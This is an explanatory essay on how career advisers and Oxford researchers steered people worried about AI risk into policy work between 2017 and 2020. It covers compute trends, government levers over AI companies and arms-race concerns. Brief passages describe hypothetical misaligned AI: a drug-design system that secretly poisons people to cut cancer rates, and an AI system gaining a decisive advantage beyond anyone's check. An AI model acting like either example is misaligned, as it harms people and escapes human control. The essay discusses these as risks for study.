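# How people worried about AI risk were steered into policy careers, 2017 to 2020

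## The career advice of 2017 to 2019 and who it was for

80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do the most good. In 2017 it began urging readers who worried about advanced AI to consider government, think tanks and policy research alongside technical work. Much of the thinking behind this advice came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. The main audience was the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. The advice relied on the expectation that governments would be able to compel or restrain the companies building AI. Over the next few years some of those readers took jobs in Washington, London and Brussels.

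Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, warned in the organisation's 2017 profile of AI risk that machines might far exceed human intelligence this century, and that nobody knew how to give such a machine a goal it would pursue as its makers intended. He gave the example of a drug-design program whose goal is to lower cancer rates. The program finds that the surest compound is one that kills people before they are old enough to get cancer, and it packages the poison with a useful drug so that everyone takes it. Researchers use the terms "alignment" and "the control problem" for the task of matching a machine's goals to human intentions. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1 and 10%.

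Policy jobs address a different part of the worry about AI. Daniel Dewey ran grants on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he separated misalignment risks, where AI systems don't reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which come from how influential actors react to the technology. For example, two countries could race into a war over AI even if every system involved did exactly what its operators wanted.

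In an undated account of its work, 80,000 Hours describes its audience as talented graduates aged 20 to 40, and its purpose as filling the skill shortages that hold back work on the world's most pressing problems. So its advice went mostly to people early in their careers, and always depended partly on where it judged the shortage to be that year.

The advice came from a small, closely connected group of people. 80,000 Hours was then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also ran a fund for donations to AI safety groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and newcomers had to read his book *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI (2017) reported work by a technical safety team and by a Strategic AI Research Centre that studied AI policy. Miles Brundage, a researcher there, wrote the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours.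 In the acknowledgements, he thanks Carrick Flynn, Allan Dafoe, Niel Bowerman and Helen Toner for comments. Those four went on to write or record most of the later advice, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What people heard before 2017

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (April 2016) described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics, aimed at keeping an AI's goals in line with human intentions even if it became much more intelligent than people. Its summary does not name any public office or think tank.

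People who couldn't do the research could fund it by earning to give, the effective altruist term for taking a well-paid job in order to donate a good part of the salary. The usual recipients were FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that took up the subject in the early 2000s. By the time of his 2017 profile, though, Wiblin thought that technical research was shorter of researchers than of money. He listed five ways to help, with technical research first, strategy and policy research second, and earning to give last, as a reasonable option for people whom no other role suited. He suggested technical research to people capable of completing a PhD at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject.

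That left plenty of worried people without an obvious job. In *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment?*, posted in February 2017, the forum user Raemon (2017) tried to work out what to tell people who were convinced that AI mattered but unsure whether they had the talent to contribute. The popular answer was that the field needed clever, self-directed thinkers and that nobody could tell them exactly what to do. Raemon complained that only a few sorts of people could realistically help on those terms.

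The advice said little about governments, which had more to do with how people pictured the arrival of powerful AI than with any general objection at 80,000 Hours. In July 2013, the organization had already called party politics and the policy side of the civil service promising careers that its members largely neglected (80,000 Hours, 2013). Nick Beckstead, a researcher and funder at Open Philanthropy, summarized the common picture of AI in an appendix to Brundage's guide. He wrote that the most important strategic consideration he knew of was that a "fast takeoff" might give someone, or some AI system, a "decisive strategic advantage". A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that nobody else, including states, can check whoever holds it.

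If that is how things go, one team, possibly a small one, would make the breakthrough before anyone else, and a legislature would have no time to hold hearings, let alone pass a law. The outcome would depend on whether that team's design was safe when it started running. The useful work beforehand would be to figure out what a safe design looks like or to fund the people who are trying. A career in a ministry would not help much, because officials would find out too late.

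This reasoning is mostly implicit in the early advice, and it had gaps. A government could itself be the "someone" with the lead, and Beckstead offered his remark as an insight for AI policy, not as a reason to avoid it. Wiblin also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expected machines to overtake people gradually, with the gains spread too widely for any one actor to become especially influential. In June 2017, in the first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), Wiblin asked Brundage about international agreements to slow AI down. Brundage answered that computing power and talent were concentrated in a fairly small number of organisations, and that there was "pretty much no chance of some random person" outcompeting them. He was describing a different sort of front-runner, a handful of large, visible organisations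 that a state could at least find.

The change in the advice took about two years. On 30 September 2018, 80,000 Hours announced *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018), which it called one of the most important articles it would publish that year. The article listed ten "priority paths", with AI policy and strategy first and technical safety research second. Earning to give had been reduced to one entry, quantitative trading, in ninth place. The order may not have been a strict ranking, but readers were unlikely to conclude from it that policy was a fallback for people who couldn't do the maths.

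### What the terms meant

Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and other bodies make policy too. Under his definition, an AI company makes AI policy when it decides whether to publish its source code, so a job at DeepMind or OpenAI, the two leading AI companies of the period, could count as a policy career.

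AI strategy was the study of the largest questions behind those decisions, such as whether the world is better off if a few actors or many control advanced AI. People used the terms loosely. Brundage put most strategy questions under long-term AI policy, and many people used "AI policy and strategy" as a single term.

Short-term AI policy covered problems that society already had in 2017, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes. Long-term AI policy covered problems that would arise only once AI was much more advanced, or that would become much worse then. One of Brundage's examples is geopolitical instability caused by superintelligent AI. The 80,000 Hours advice was about long-term policy, and it treated short-term work mainly as a way to get experience and credibility.

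Brundage admitted that the line between the two was "not very solid". The long-term problems might arrive early if people were overestimating the time to advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update July 2017* (2017) reported a survey of hundreds of AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years, though they disagreed widely. In 2017, most people who used "long-term" meant decades, so a graduate who spent five or ten years working up through a government department could expect to be established there before advanced AI arrived.

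### How small the field was

Funding is the best measure of the field's size at the start of 2017. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk that superintelligent machines would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. His totals were $1.75 million for 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which he called a very loose guess. Wiblin gave $9 million for the same year in the body of his profile and $10 million in its summary table, so the estimates roughly agree, though they probably share some sources.

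Spending overstates how many people the field gained. Farquhar estimated that each company researcher cost about $300,000 a year, and several researchers had just moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised total spending without adding anybody. By his count, MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, while OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had around one. The biggest teams had roughly a dozen people in total, not counting academics with grants.

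Policy and strategy were smaller still, and falling behind. In 2016 total spending doubled, while strategy budgets grew by about 20%. AI Impacts lists FHI, together with its strategy centre, as the only large group of the kind. Dafoe's team at Yale, which studied the global politics of AI, was one of several new groups that mostly paid low salaries or none. Farquhar guessed that strategy lagged because nobody had a clear route for training people in non-technical work, whereas a would-be technical researcher could at least start with a machine learning PhD. His count left out near-term policy, where most of the activity was. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. The larger and faster-growing part was about things like driverless cars and drones.

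Wiblin estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. 80,000 Hours also published a narrower estimate, in its career review *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, of perhaps 20 to 50 full-time researchers on technical safety and "only a handful" on strategy or long-term policy. According to the review, it was hard until recently to become a policy researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so in the field. Both estimates could be right, because Wiblin may have counted some non-research staff, who he thought made up around half of a research organisation.

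The 20-to-50 estimate most likely dates from between 2017 and 2019, with later editors updating the text around it. The copy of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum contains the words "As of December 2021", but the figure is almost certainly not a count for that month. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton and 80000_Hours, 2023) put the total at about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and estimated that three quarters of them, or some 300, did technical research. For both numbers to hold, the technical field would have had to grow at least sixfold in thirteen months. The review also calls the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which opened in 2019, "a new think tank", which suggests an earlier date too. The estimate is also reasonably consistent with Farquhar's headcounts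 for the end of 2016. No surviving edition confirms the year, however, so it is certain only that the figure was in print by December 2021.

### The main documents

Brundage's guide also mixes text from different dates. It now opens with a warning that the article is more than five years old, and its reading list includes an item from 2022, yet it still includes the statement that OpenAI did not exist two years ago, which was just about true in 2017. Its definitions probably date from the first edition. The 10% figure may too, but that is less certain.

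- 6 June 2017: Wiblin's podcast interview with Brundage on the need for AI strategists and policy experts.
- 7 June 2017: Brundage's guide, on the 80,000 Hours website.
- 27 September 2017: Carrick Flynn's essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), on why research had to come first. The essay now bears the label "No longer endorsed".
- 2017: Allan Dafoe's talk *The AI Revolution and International Politics*, a half-hour introduction to the subject.
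- 2018: Dafoe's 80,000 Hours podcast, on the possibility that AI will destabilise global politics.
- 30 September 2018: 80,000 Hours' announcement of its ten priority paths.
- 2018: Jade Leung's talk, which made the case for AI companies over governments.
- Early 2019: Niel Bowerman's article for 80,000 Hours, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*.
- 2019: Helen Toner's 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded after she had helped to build the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

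## Why governments were expected to have power over large AI companies

Brundage told Wiblin in 2017 that a handful of organisations held most of the talent and computing power. If so, governments had specific organisations to regulate. The argument linking this to a career in government is spread across talks, podcasts, career articles and a doctoral thesis. Roughly, the argument is that advanced AI will take so much money and computing power that only a few large organisations can build it. Organisations of that size have offices, staff, suppliers and contracts, so governments can enforce laws against them. Governments will want to do so, above all for military reasons. Once they step in, they can stop developers from cutting back on safety to get ahead of one another, or they can make that competition worse.

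People tended to summarize all this by saying that governments would have power over AI companies. That combines three claims: that governments could act on the companies, that they would, and that they would do so for the sake of safety. Given what was known in 2019, the first claim was well supported, the second was a reasonable forecast, and the third had very little support.

### Compute and the size of the developers

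In a 2017 talk, Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led FHI's work on AI governance, was already citing computing hardware as a cause of AI progress, alongside algorithms, talent and data. He noted that hardware kept improving exponentially. He added that five or six of the ten most valuable firms in the world were AI companies, naming Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Moore's Law, at one doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. These figures were corrected after publication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after OpenAI's post, quotes the original doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's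 Law. The 18-month figure works out to a twelvefold increase.

*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the fuller copy of OpenAI's post, estimates the number of operations used to train a single model, which OpenAI thought was the measure most likely to track how powerful the best models were. The company aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. The number rose about tenfold a year, partly because chips improved but mostly because researchers found ways to run more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Even so, OpenAI believed the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Many organisations could have afforded that in 2018, so the idea that only the largest companies could compete was still a forecast.

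Ryan Carey worked out where the forecast led. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the bill for the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that the richest technology companies could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. They would hit that ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could go to $200 billion, or 1% of national output, which is what it had spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and would hit its own ceiling in 5 to 6 years. (A slip in the conversion makes all these periods a few months too long.)

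If the trend Carey studied held, private companies would drop out around 2022, and for about a year afterwards only a state could pay for the next step. This supports the compute argument, though Carey was asking when the trend would have to end and drew no conclusion about state power.

The trend did not hold. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a later forum post, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At the old rate, it would have doubled about ten times. OpenAI's appendix also lists important results that needed very little compute. One is "Attention is all you need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. It used 0.089 units on OpenAI's scale, while AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 by Carey's figure, about 20,000 times as much. So a small team could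 still have the decisive idea, even if a large company was better placed to exploit it.

In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Dafoe said that training a system took between one and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. He was discussing how fast AI might advance, not regulation, but the difference creates further difficulties for governments. Training is expensive and conspicuous. Once it is over, a buyer or a thief could run the system on far less hardware, in places a government would find much harder to watch.

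The other difficulty was that a government could easily locate DeepMind without knowing what its researchers were about to finish. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Dafoe thought it surprised the world largely because DeepMind had put more talent and resources into Go than outsiders realised.

### What the law could do to a company

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), the later form of Niel Bowerman's article, briefly lists the government's tools for influencing companies, including taxes and tax breaks, regulation, antitrust action, the power to make companies put government contracts first, and "many other levers". The surviving copy dates from July 2023, and so does its claim that the federal budget, at about $6.4 trillion a year, is close to the combined annual revenue of the world's 19 largest companies.

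Slides by Dafoe (2019) list a project with Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe on what levers of influence the US government had over AI companies. The group's answer, *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), reviewed the government's tools under existing law. It was published in March 2021, so the readers who went to Washington in 2018 and 2019 did so before the researchers had finished checking what the government could do.

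*AI Policy Levers* was written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dafoe's group within FHI. Its summary ranks ten tools by how likely the government was to use them for explicit national security purposes. The table lists them in that order, after regulation and tax, which are not among the ten.

| Tool | How it acts on an AI company | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Requires every developer to do something, such as test a system before release, and punishes those who don't | Lawmakers have to know what to require |
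| Tax | Makes an activity dearer or cheaper, for example through a credit for safety research | A rich company can pay and carry on |
| Federal research funding | Pays for the work an agency wants, with conditions attached | A company with its own money can decline |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Let a federal committee review foreign stakes in US firms, and let the president block them | They bite on start-ups short of capital, much less on Google |
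| Export controls | Require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to share some of it with foreign staff at home | Software crosses borders easily |
| Visa vetting | Delays or keeps out foreign researchers whom the company wants to hire | The researchers may join a rival abroad |
| Extended visa pathways | Make foreign hiring easier, a favour the state can grant | They give no control over the work |
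| Secrecy orders | Forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention | They reach only what a company tries to patent |
| Prepublication screening | Lets officials read research before it appears and seek changes | It often relies on consent or on a funding condition |
| Defense Production Act | Makes a company fill government orders before those of other customers | Congress wrote it to get goods made, not to hold research back |
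| Antitrust enforcement | Blocks mergers or splits a company up | More and smaller rivals might race harder |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Treats certain information as classified from the moment anyone creates it | It grew up around nuclear weapons data |

The Defense Production Act connects the compute argument to the legal one. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the army could restock quickly (Schadlow 2025, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*), and governments have since used it in hundreds of ways. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues for applying it to AI. AI development needs hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computational capacity, so a law that lets the government secure those things and decide who gets them first is a national security tool. An order to a chip supplier or a data-centre operator could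 put a developer's own training run behind other work without anyone in government having to understand the model.

Funding, by contrast, gave governments little power over the biggest companies. By 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced $2 billion for AI, to be spent over several years. By Carey's figures, Google spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017 alone.

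The five tools that GovAI judged most likely to be used either give companies something (research money, easier hiring) or keep technology away from foreigners. None of them requires an American developer to test a system properly or to wait. The ranking covers only national security uses under current law, so it doesn't show that safety rules were impossible. But most safety requirements would have needed a new law, so the government's many tools were less reassuring than they sounded.

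It was also unclear what such a statute would forbid. The American planners who proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 could identify steps in the nuclear fuel cycle that were dangerous in themselves. Dafoe told Wiblin that AI has no such clear division between safe and dangerous work, because a system built for one task can often be used for a riskier one. Legislators might therefore struggle to define the offence even if they knew which company worried them.

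### Satellites, biotechnology and encryption

Leung, who was head of research at GovAI, tested the idea of state control against history in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). She models how the state, firms and researchers deal with one another as a technology matures, and compares the model with three American cases: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Dafoe was one of her examiners and she thanks him for his thinking on state leverage, so the thesis and his talks are not independent evidence.

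In all three cases, the state funded a shrinking share of research over time and came to depend more on what firms made. It also tried harder to stop firms from passing the technology to adversaries. The people giving career advice expected roughly the same pattern with AI, with governments losing influence as funders and using legal restrictions instead.

How well the restrictions worked depended a good deal on who the customers were. Aerospace companies, including newer ones such as SpaceX and Blue Origin, relied on government contracts, so the US government could impose export controls on satellites against the industry's interests. Biotechnology and cryptography firms earned only a small part of their revenue from the government.

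In cryptography, the science of codes, government control failed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep others from getting strong encryption. Leung writes that it tried seizing patents under the Invention Secrecy Act, reviewing papers before publication, pressing researchers to retract, restricting grants, and covertly promoting weaker standards. These efforts had little lasting success. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years over the export rules and then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code and won rulings that treated source code as protected speech. By 2000 the government had given up most of its limits on exporting commercial encryption.

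Even here, the government found it easier to influence companies than to control cryptography. Apple and Google publicly refused to hand user data to the NSA, but Leung found that less visible service providers and infrastructure operators cooperated.

AI looked like a mixture of these cases. A trained model is a file, and people can copy it as they copied PGP. The machines that train it are large and expensive, more like satellites. But the leading AI companies didn't depend on government contracts, which had been the main source of the state's power over aerospace companies. Leung suspected that states might be slower to restrain industries with civilian origins, but judged that three cases were too few to test the idea.

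She nevertheless predicted that the state would become more inclined and more able to control AI, and that it would use tools such as export controls. In an interview the same month, Future of Life Institute's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), she said she thought export controls were unlikely to achieve what the US wanted from them in AI. They had worked on weapons that officials could see and touch, she said, but had become less effective the more Washington applied them to things like cryptography.

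### Why states would want to step in

The main argument was military. 80,000 Hours reasoned that the United States had stayed a superpower largely by keeping ahead in technology, and that its armed forces would not leave such a useful technology alone. Dafoe raised a more specific worry with Wiblin. Better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors might reveal most of the submarines and mobile launchers that carry nuclear missiles. These are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal for an enemy to destroy, so a government that believed AI might expose them could hardly treat it like any other industry.

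He also expected an economic motive. AI services might form a natural global oligopoly, because serving one more user costs almost nothing and every user supplies data that improves the product. Countries without a Google or an Amazon would then try to build national champions, as they once had in oil, cars and aircraft. China had already kept American companies out and built up its own. The concentration that made companies look easy to regulate also gives governments a reason to protect them, and a government that has spent years building up a company is unlikely to slow it down.

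By mid-2019 governments were showing plenty of interest in AI. Leung's thesis mentions more than two dozen national AI strategies, a Chinese plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and a National Security Commission on AI that Congress set up in 2018. Nearly all of this interest was in getting more AI, or getting it before a rival did.

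Governments showed less interest in the dangers. When an audience member asked in 2017 about President Obama's remarks on AI risk, Dafoe recalled that Obama had hesitated and then said his advisers did not consider superintelligence a pressing concern. Dafoe expected many people in government to dismiss the subject, but he still thought governments were "likely to get more involved" at some point. Leung went further in 2019, saying that, based on the historical record, the state would be involved much more significantly "very soon".

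There were reasons to doubt that governments would have this power. Leung herself described an adversarial relationship between Silicon Valley and Washington, and a government with little technical knowledge and many other problems. She opens her thesis by observing that global corporations, which put commercial aims ahead of national interests, now lead strategic technologies. A state that needs such companies for its own defence has less freedom to punish them.

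### Preventing a race, or starting one

The case for intervention depended on the idea that competition could make AI less safe. Dafoe conjectured in 2017 that making an AI system do what its builders want may not be especially hard if they have time to test the finished system, but may be almost impossible if they don't. If so, safety depends heavily on whether developers are able to wait. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on a race to the finish in which "corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut".

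Suppose two companies are close to finishing similar AI systems, and each would like six more months for testing. If only one waits, the other launches first and gets the customers, so each may skip the testing even though both would prefer that neither did. This is a race to the bottom, and a law that requires both companies to test removes the disadvantage of waiting. Voluntary promises are weaker because each company has to trust the other to keep its word.

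But a national law doesn't apply in other countries. If the rival is in another country, a safety rule at home appears to give that country an advantage, and the companies under the rule have an incentive to say so. Hassabis similarly said, in the passage Dafoe quoted, that the problem gets harder once national governments are involved. Governments can also put more money into a race than companies can, and they have armies.

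Dafoe warned that talk alone could start an AI race between countries. If officials in one country believe that officials in another regard AI as decisive, they have to prepare for how that belief might affect the other country's behaviour, even if they don't share it. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which the press and national security analysts seized on. Putin had apparently made the remark off the cuff while praising schoolchildren's science projects on television, and had added that Russia would share its AI with the world.

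80,000 Hours wrote that governments could contribute to a race to the bottom on safety or actively prevent one. That was accurate, but it was an odd basis for confidence in state power, because the military motive that made governments likely to intervene was also the motive most likely to produce a race. Leung saw a sign of this in the export controls then under discussion, which she thought pointed towards a world of rival economic blocs. In 2017 Dafoe called stopping AI altogether politically infeasible. He hoped instead that governments would improve the conditions of the race or agree not to race.

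### Who defended which claim

80,000 Hours stated most flatly that states can act on AI companies, and Fischer and colleagues later did the legal work to support that claim. Dafoe treated it more as an open question. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (August 2018), describes AI as a "potent general purpose technology" and reports that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within decades. He told Wiblin that the agenda had three parts: the technical landscape, AI politics, and the design of institutions. An abstract of his Stanford talk on the same material, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, lists the questions under politics: who the relevant actors are, what their interests are, and "what can they do?" Carey and OpenAI contributed only the premise about compute.

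Leung made the strongest case that states will act, and she made testable predictions. Dafoe agreed in milder terms. 80,000 Hours called government involvement likely, though it also described the eventual extent as uncertain in its 2023 text.

None of them predicted that states would act for safety. Leung came closest to predicting the opposite. She had found that substantial regulation mostly followed frightening public failures, which was a bad way to get careful rules. The career advice did not need the third claim to be true. In a sense it needed the question to be open, because a few hundred extra officials would add little if governments were going to protect the public from AI anyway, and would be wasting their time if nothing could move governments. Leung said it was worth trying to influence what the US government did once it started to engage seriously. She wanted sensible people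 to start working towards influential positions early, because reaching them takes years. In July 2019 her strong intuition was that it was "not quite the right time" for specific policies, so she could not yet tell people what to do once they reached those positions.

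## The case for research first and influential jobs as preparation

In 2019, Leung advised people to start working towards an influential position before anyone could tell them what to do with it. Brundage had given a cautious version of this advice in June 2017, and Carrick Flynn had given a bolder one that September. Both worked at FHI, and both thought research had to come first, because there were hardly any sound proposals for officials to carry out.

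### Four kinds of role and nine employers

Brundage divided the work into direct research, jobs inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting more people into the field. He put research ahead of advocacy for the time being because advocates had few good proposals to promote. Advocacy might matter a great deal later if a solution needed many groups to agree to it.

Brundage spent most of the guide on the difference between researchers, who work out which policies would help, and practitioners, who put policies into effect, though one person could do some of each. Practitioners needed stronger social skills, and Beckstead, answering questions in the appendix, expected office politics to matter more to them than to researchers. Brundage called the practitioners' jobs hugely influential, but he didn't think anyone could yet tell which of them would turn out to be important.

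He estimated that long-term work made up less than 10% of AI policy, so few organisations would pay a researcher to do it. His "nearly comprehensive" list of employers consists of GovAI, two research centres at Cambridge, DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for a New American Security, and Harvard's Belfer Center. He was unsure where in the US government such research belonged, and suggested the defence and intelligence agencies or the White House science office.

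The 2017 list was slightly different. GovAI did not have that name yet, and FHI, where Brundage worked, is missing from the current list, so an editor probably replaced FHI with GovAI. Editors also added Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and the links that send US citizens to Bowerman's article. The guide now recommends only certain teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, chiefly those working on safety, policy and security, and that restriction could be original or added later. The advice on practitioners looks original because it appears next to Brundage's remarks that the United Nations was "currently launching" an AI centre and that the European Parliament had recently asked the European Commission to explore policies for AI, both of which fit 2017.

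In that passage he wrote that long-term policy practice, as opposed to research, would probably not become especially critical for years, and that the best employer would depend on which policies people came up with in the meantime. Readers without clear credentials might therefore spend the next few years building career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that help people get more influential jobs. Other things being equal, they should then aim for the highest post they could get in a government or a major AI company. He regarded local and state government mainly as a place to gain experience, with exceptions such as California, whose rules other states might copy.

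In his interview with Wiblin, Brundage said that researchers now had a better idea of what they wanted to avoid, but didn't yet have "anything super actionable". He compared this with technical safety research a few years earlier, when people had begun to describe the problem but had no research agenda. Agendas and some results had followed quickly, and he thought policy could do the same over the next few years. He suggested one possible mechanism, in which developers would get the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, but warned twice that he hadn't fully worked it out.

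### Flynn's argument

When Flynn posted his essay, he had been FHI's main recruiter for more than a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He wrote in a personal capacity about a problem he knew from those jobs, which was that many able people wanted to help but the field had nothing for most of them to do.

Flynn began with the questions that strategists needed to answer: whether it is safer for one group or several to control advanced AI, how open researchers should be about their work, and how governments could defuse an arms race. The answers depend on one another, and nobody had settled on the concepts or methods for studying them. Flynn called the work of turning such problems into questions that other people can study "disentanglement research", a "squishy made-up term" he meant only for that post.

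Flynn thought very few people could do this kind of research. He had tried and failed, and had watched much smarter people struggle. He came to think it required an aptitude, like the one for languages, that doesn't necessarily come with other talents. The only way he knew to identify it was to see whether someone had done such research before. His example was Nick Bostrom, whose work he could appreciate as he would a great novel, without understanding how anyone produced it.

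Flynn argued that because of this shortage, the questions stay tangled and specialists have little to work on. Without the specialists' results, nobody can settle on a strategic direction, and without a direction nobody can write sound proposals for officials and lobbyists to carry out. He concluded that policy work was "mostly stalled" and that a large majority of volunteers, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. But one good untangler might create work for dozens or hundreds of others.

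Flynn made exceptions for people who knew Chinese politics, international relations, law, forecasting or quantitative social science, or who had worked at a high level in government or defence, because the field could use them straight away. It was also short of managers and administrators, and FHI alone had four such posts to fill within months. He had entered the field that way about two years earlier, when he flew over from the US at four days' notice for a three-week contract as an office manager.

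Flynn advised everyone else to prepare by getting good degrees and internships, keeping in close contact with the effective altruism community, and trying for positions of influence, especially in the US federal government. He thought trying for such a position was worthwhile even when the odds were poor, because success would be so valuable. He also suggested lobbying, electoral politics, political staff jobs and advising technology companies.

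People had to prepare before the research was finished, because the questions might take a long time to untangle while AI kept advancing. That could leave "a very narrow window" in which many well-placed people would have to act on short notice. Anyone who waited until the direction was clear to start a government career might still be in a junior post when the window closed.

### An example of untangling

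Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, supplied an example for the endnotes. He asked what the plausible scenarios for AI development look like and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as machinery did in the industrial revolution, or it might jump suddenly from roughly present-day systems to systems that are better than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought the most likely course didn't look much like either.

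Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the engineer Eric Drexler had each emphasised a different picture, and each had struggled to explain to the others exactly what he meant, partly because terms like "artificial general intelligence" and "recursive self-improvement" were too vague for people to see where they disagreed. Garfinkel wanted a list of scenarios clear enough for someone to claim that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

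Flynn's open questions included whether there should be strict liability for AI accidents, which would make a company pay for the harm its product does even if it took every care. If AI improves piecemeal, there will probably be many small accidents, courts will award damages, and companies will spend more on safety to avoid paying. If AI improves in a sudden jump, the first serious accident may do far more harm than any company could pay for. The threat of damages would then do much less to make companies careful, and inspection before launch looks like a better use of a legislator's time. Sorting the scenarios gives a lawyer or an economist something definite to study, which is all Flynn wanted from this stage, though it doesn't settle which policy is right.

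Garfinkel also asked whether people can cleanly separate medium-term issues, such as autonomous weapons and automated hacking, from long-term ones. The answer matters for career advice because, if they can't, a junior official who works on drones is already working on the long-term issues rather than just practising for them.

Readers were supposed to test their aptitude by picking a question and trying to answer it. Beckstead had suggested spending 50 to 500 hours on such a test. Several readers still couldn't tell what they were meant to produce. One had searched the FHI and MIRI websites for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples. In the same thread, a commenter who was apparently Flynn said the closest existing discipline was very good analytic philosophy, and gave Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics as examples. People kept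 using the term after the post, and editors of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki later gave it an entry, *Disentanglement research*. But in June 2019 a forum user was still asking others how they would define it.

### Why they were afraid of acting early

Flynn reported a wide consensus that, apart from a few safe recommendations, nobody should propose concrete AI policy yet. He didn't know whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether governments should spend more on AI research. In an endnote, he added that he had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law and government regulation might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and greater corporate concentration might be good. Nobody held these positions firmly, and Flynn found them all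 very counter-intuitive. Still, there isn't much of a case for lobbying hard for a policy if you can't be sure whether it helps or harms.

He also expected mistakes to be hard to reverse. A lobbyist who has just persuaded a legislature to pass a law will struggle to get it to pass the opposite one. An arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Brundage, like Dafoe, warned that careless talk might be enough to start one. Telling officials that machine intelligence will give them a strategic advantage over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, makes a race more likely. This put recruits in an awkward position, because strategic advantage was also the argument most likely to get a defence official's attention.

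More broadly, Brundage told Wiblin it wasn't clear that anyone should want governments to take the lead if that made AI look even more like a national security contest, though he thought they should hire some people who understood AI. He also worried that sensational or low-quality work would discredit the field, but less so in conversation than in the guide. He said that Terminator pictures would appear whatever anybody did, and that not acting had risks too.

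Flynn thought he could safely recommend three things to governments:

- fund safety research;
- commit to the principle that advanced AI should serve the common good;
- avoid arms races.

His tentative fourth suggestion was to fund joint research projects between governments in fairly neutral countries, with open membership and a strong commitment to the common good.

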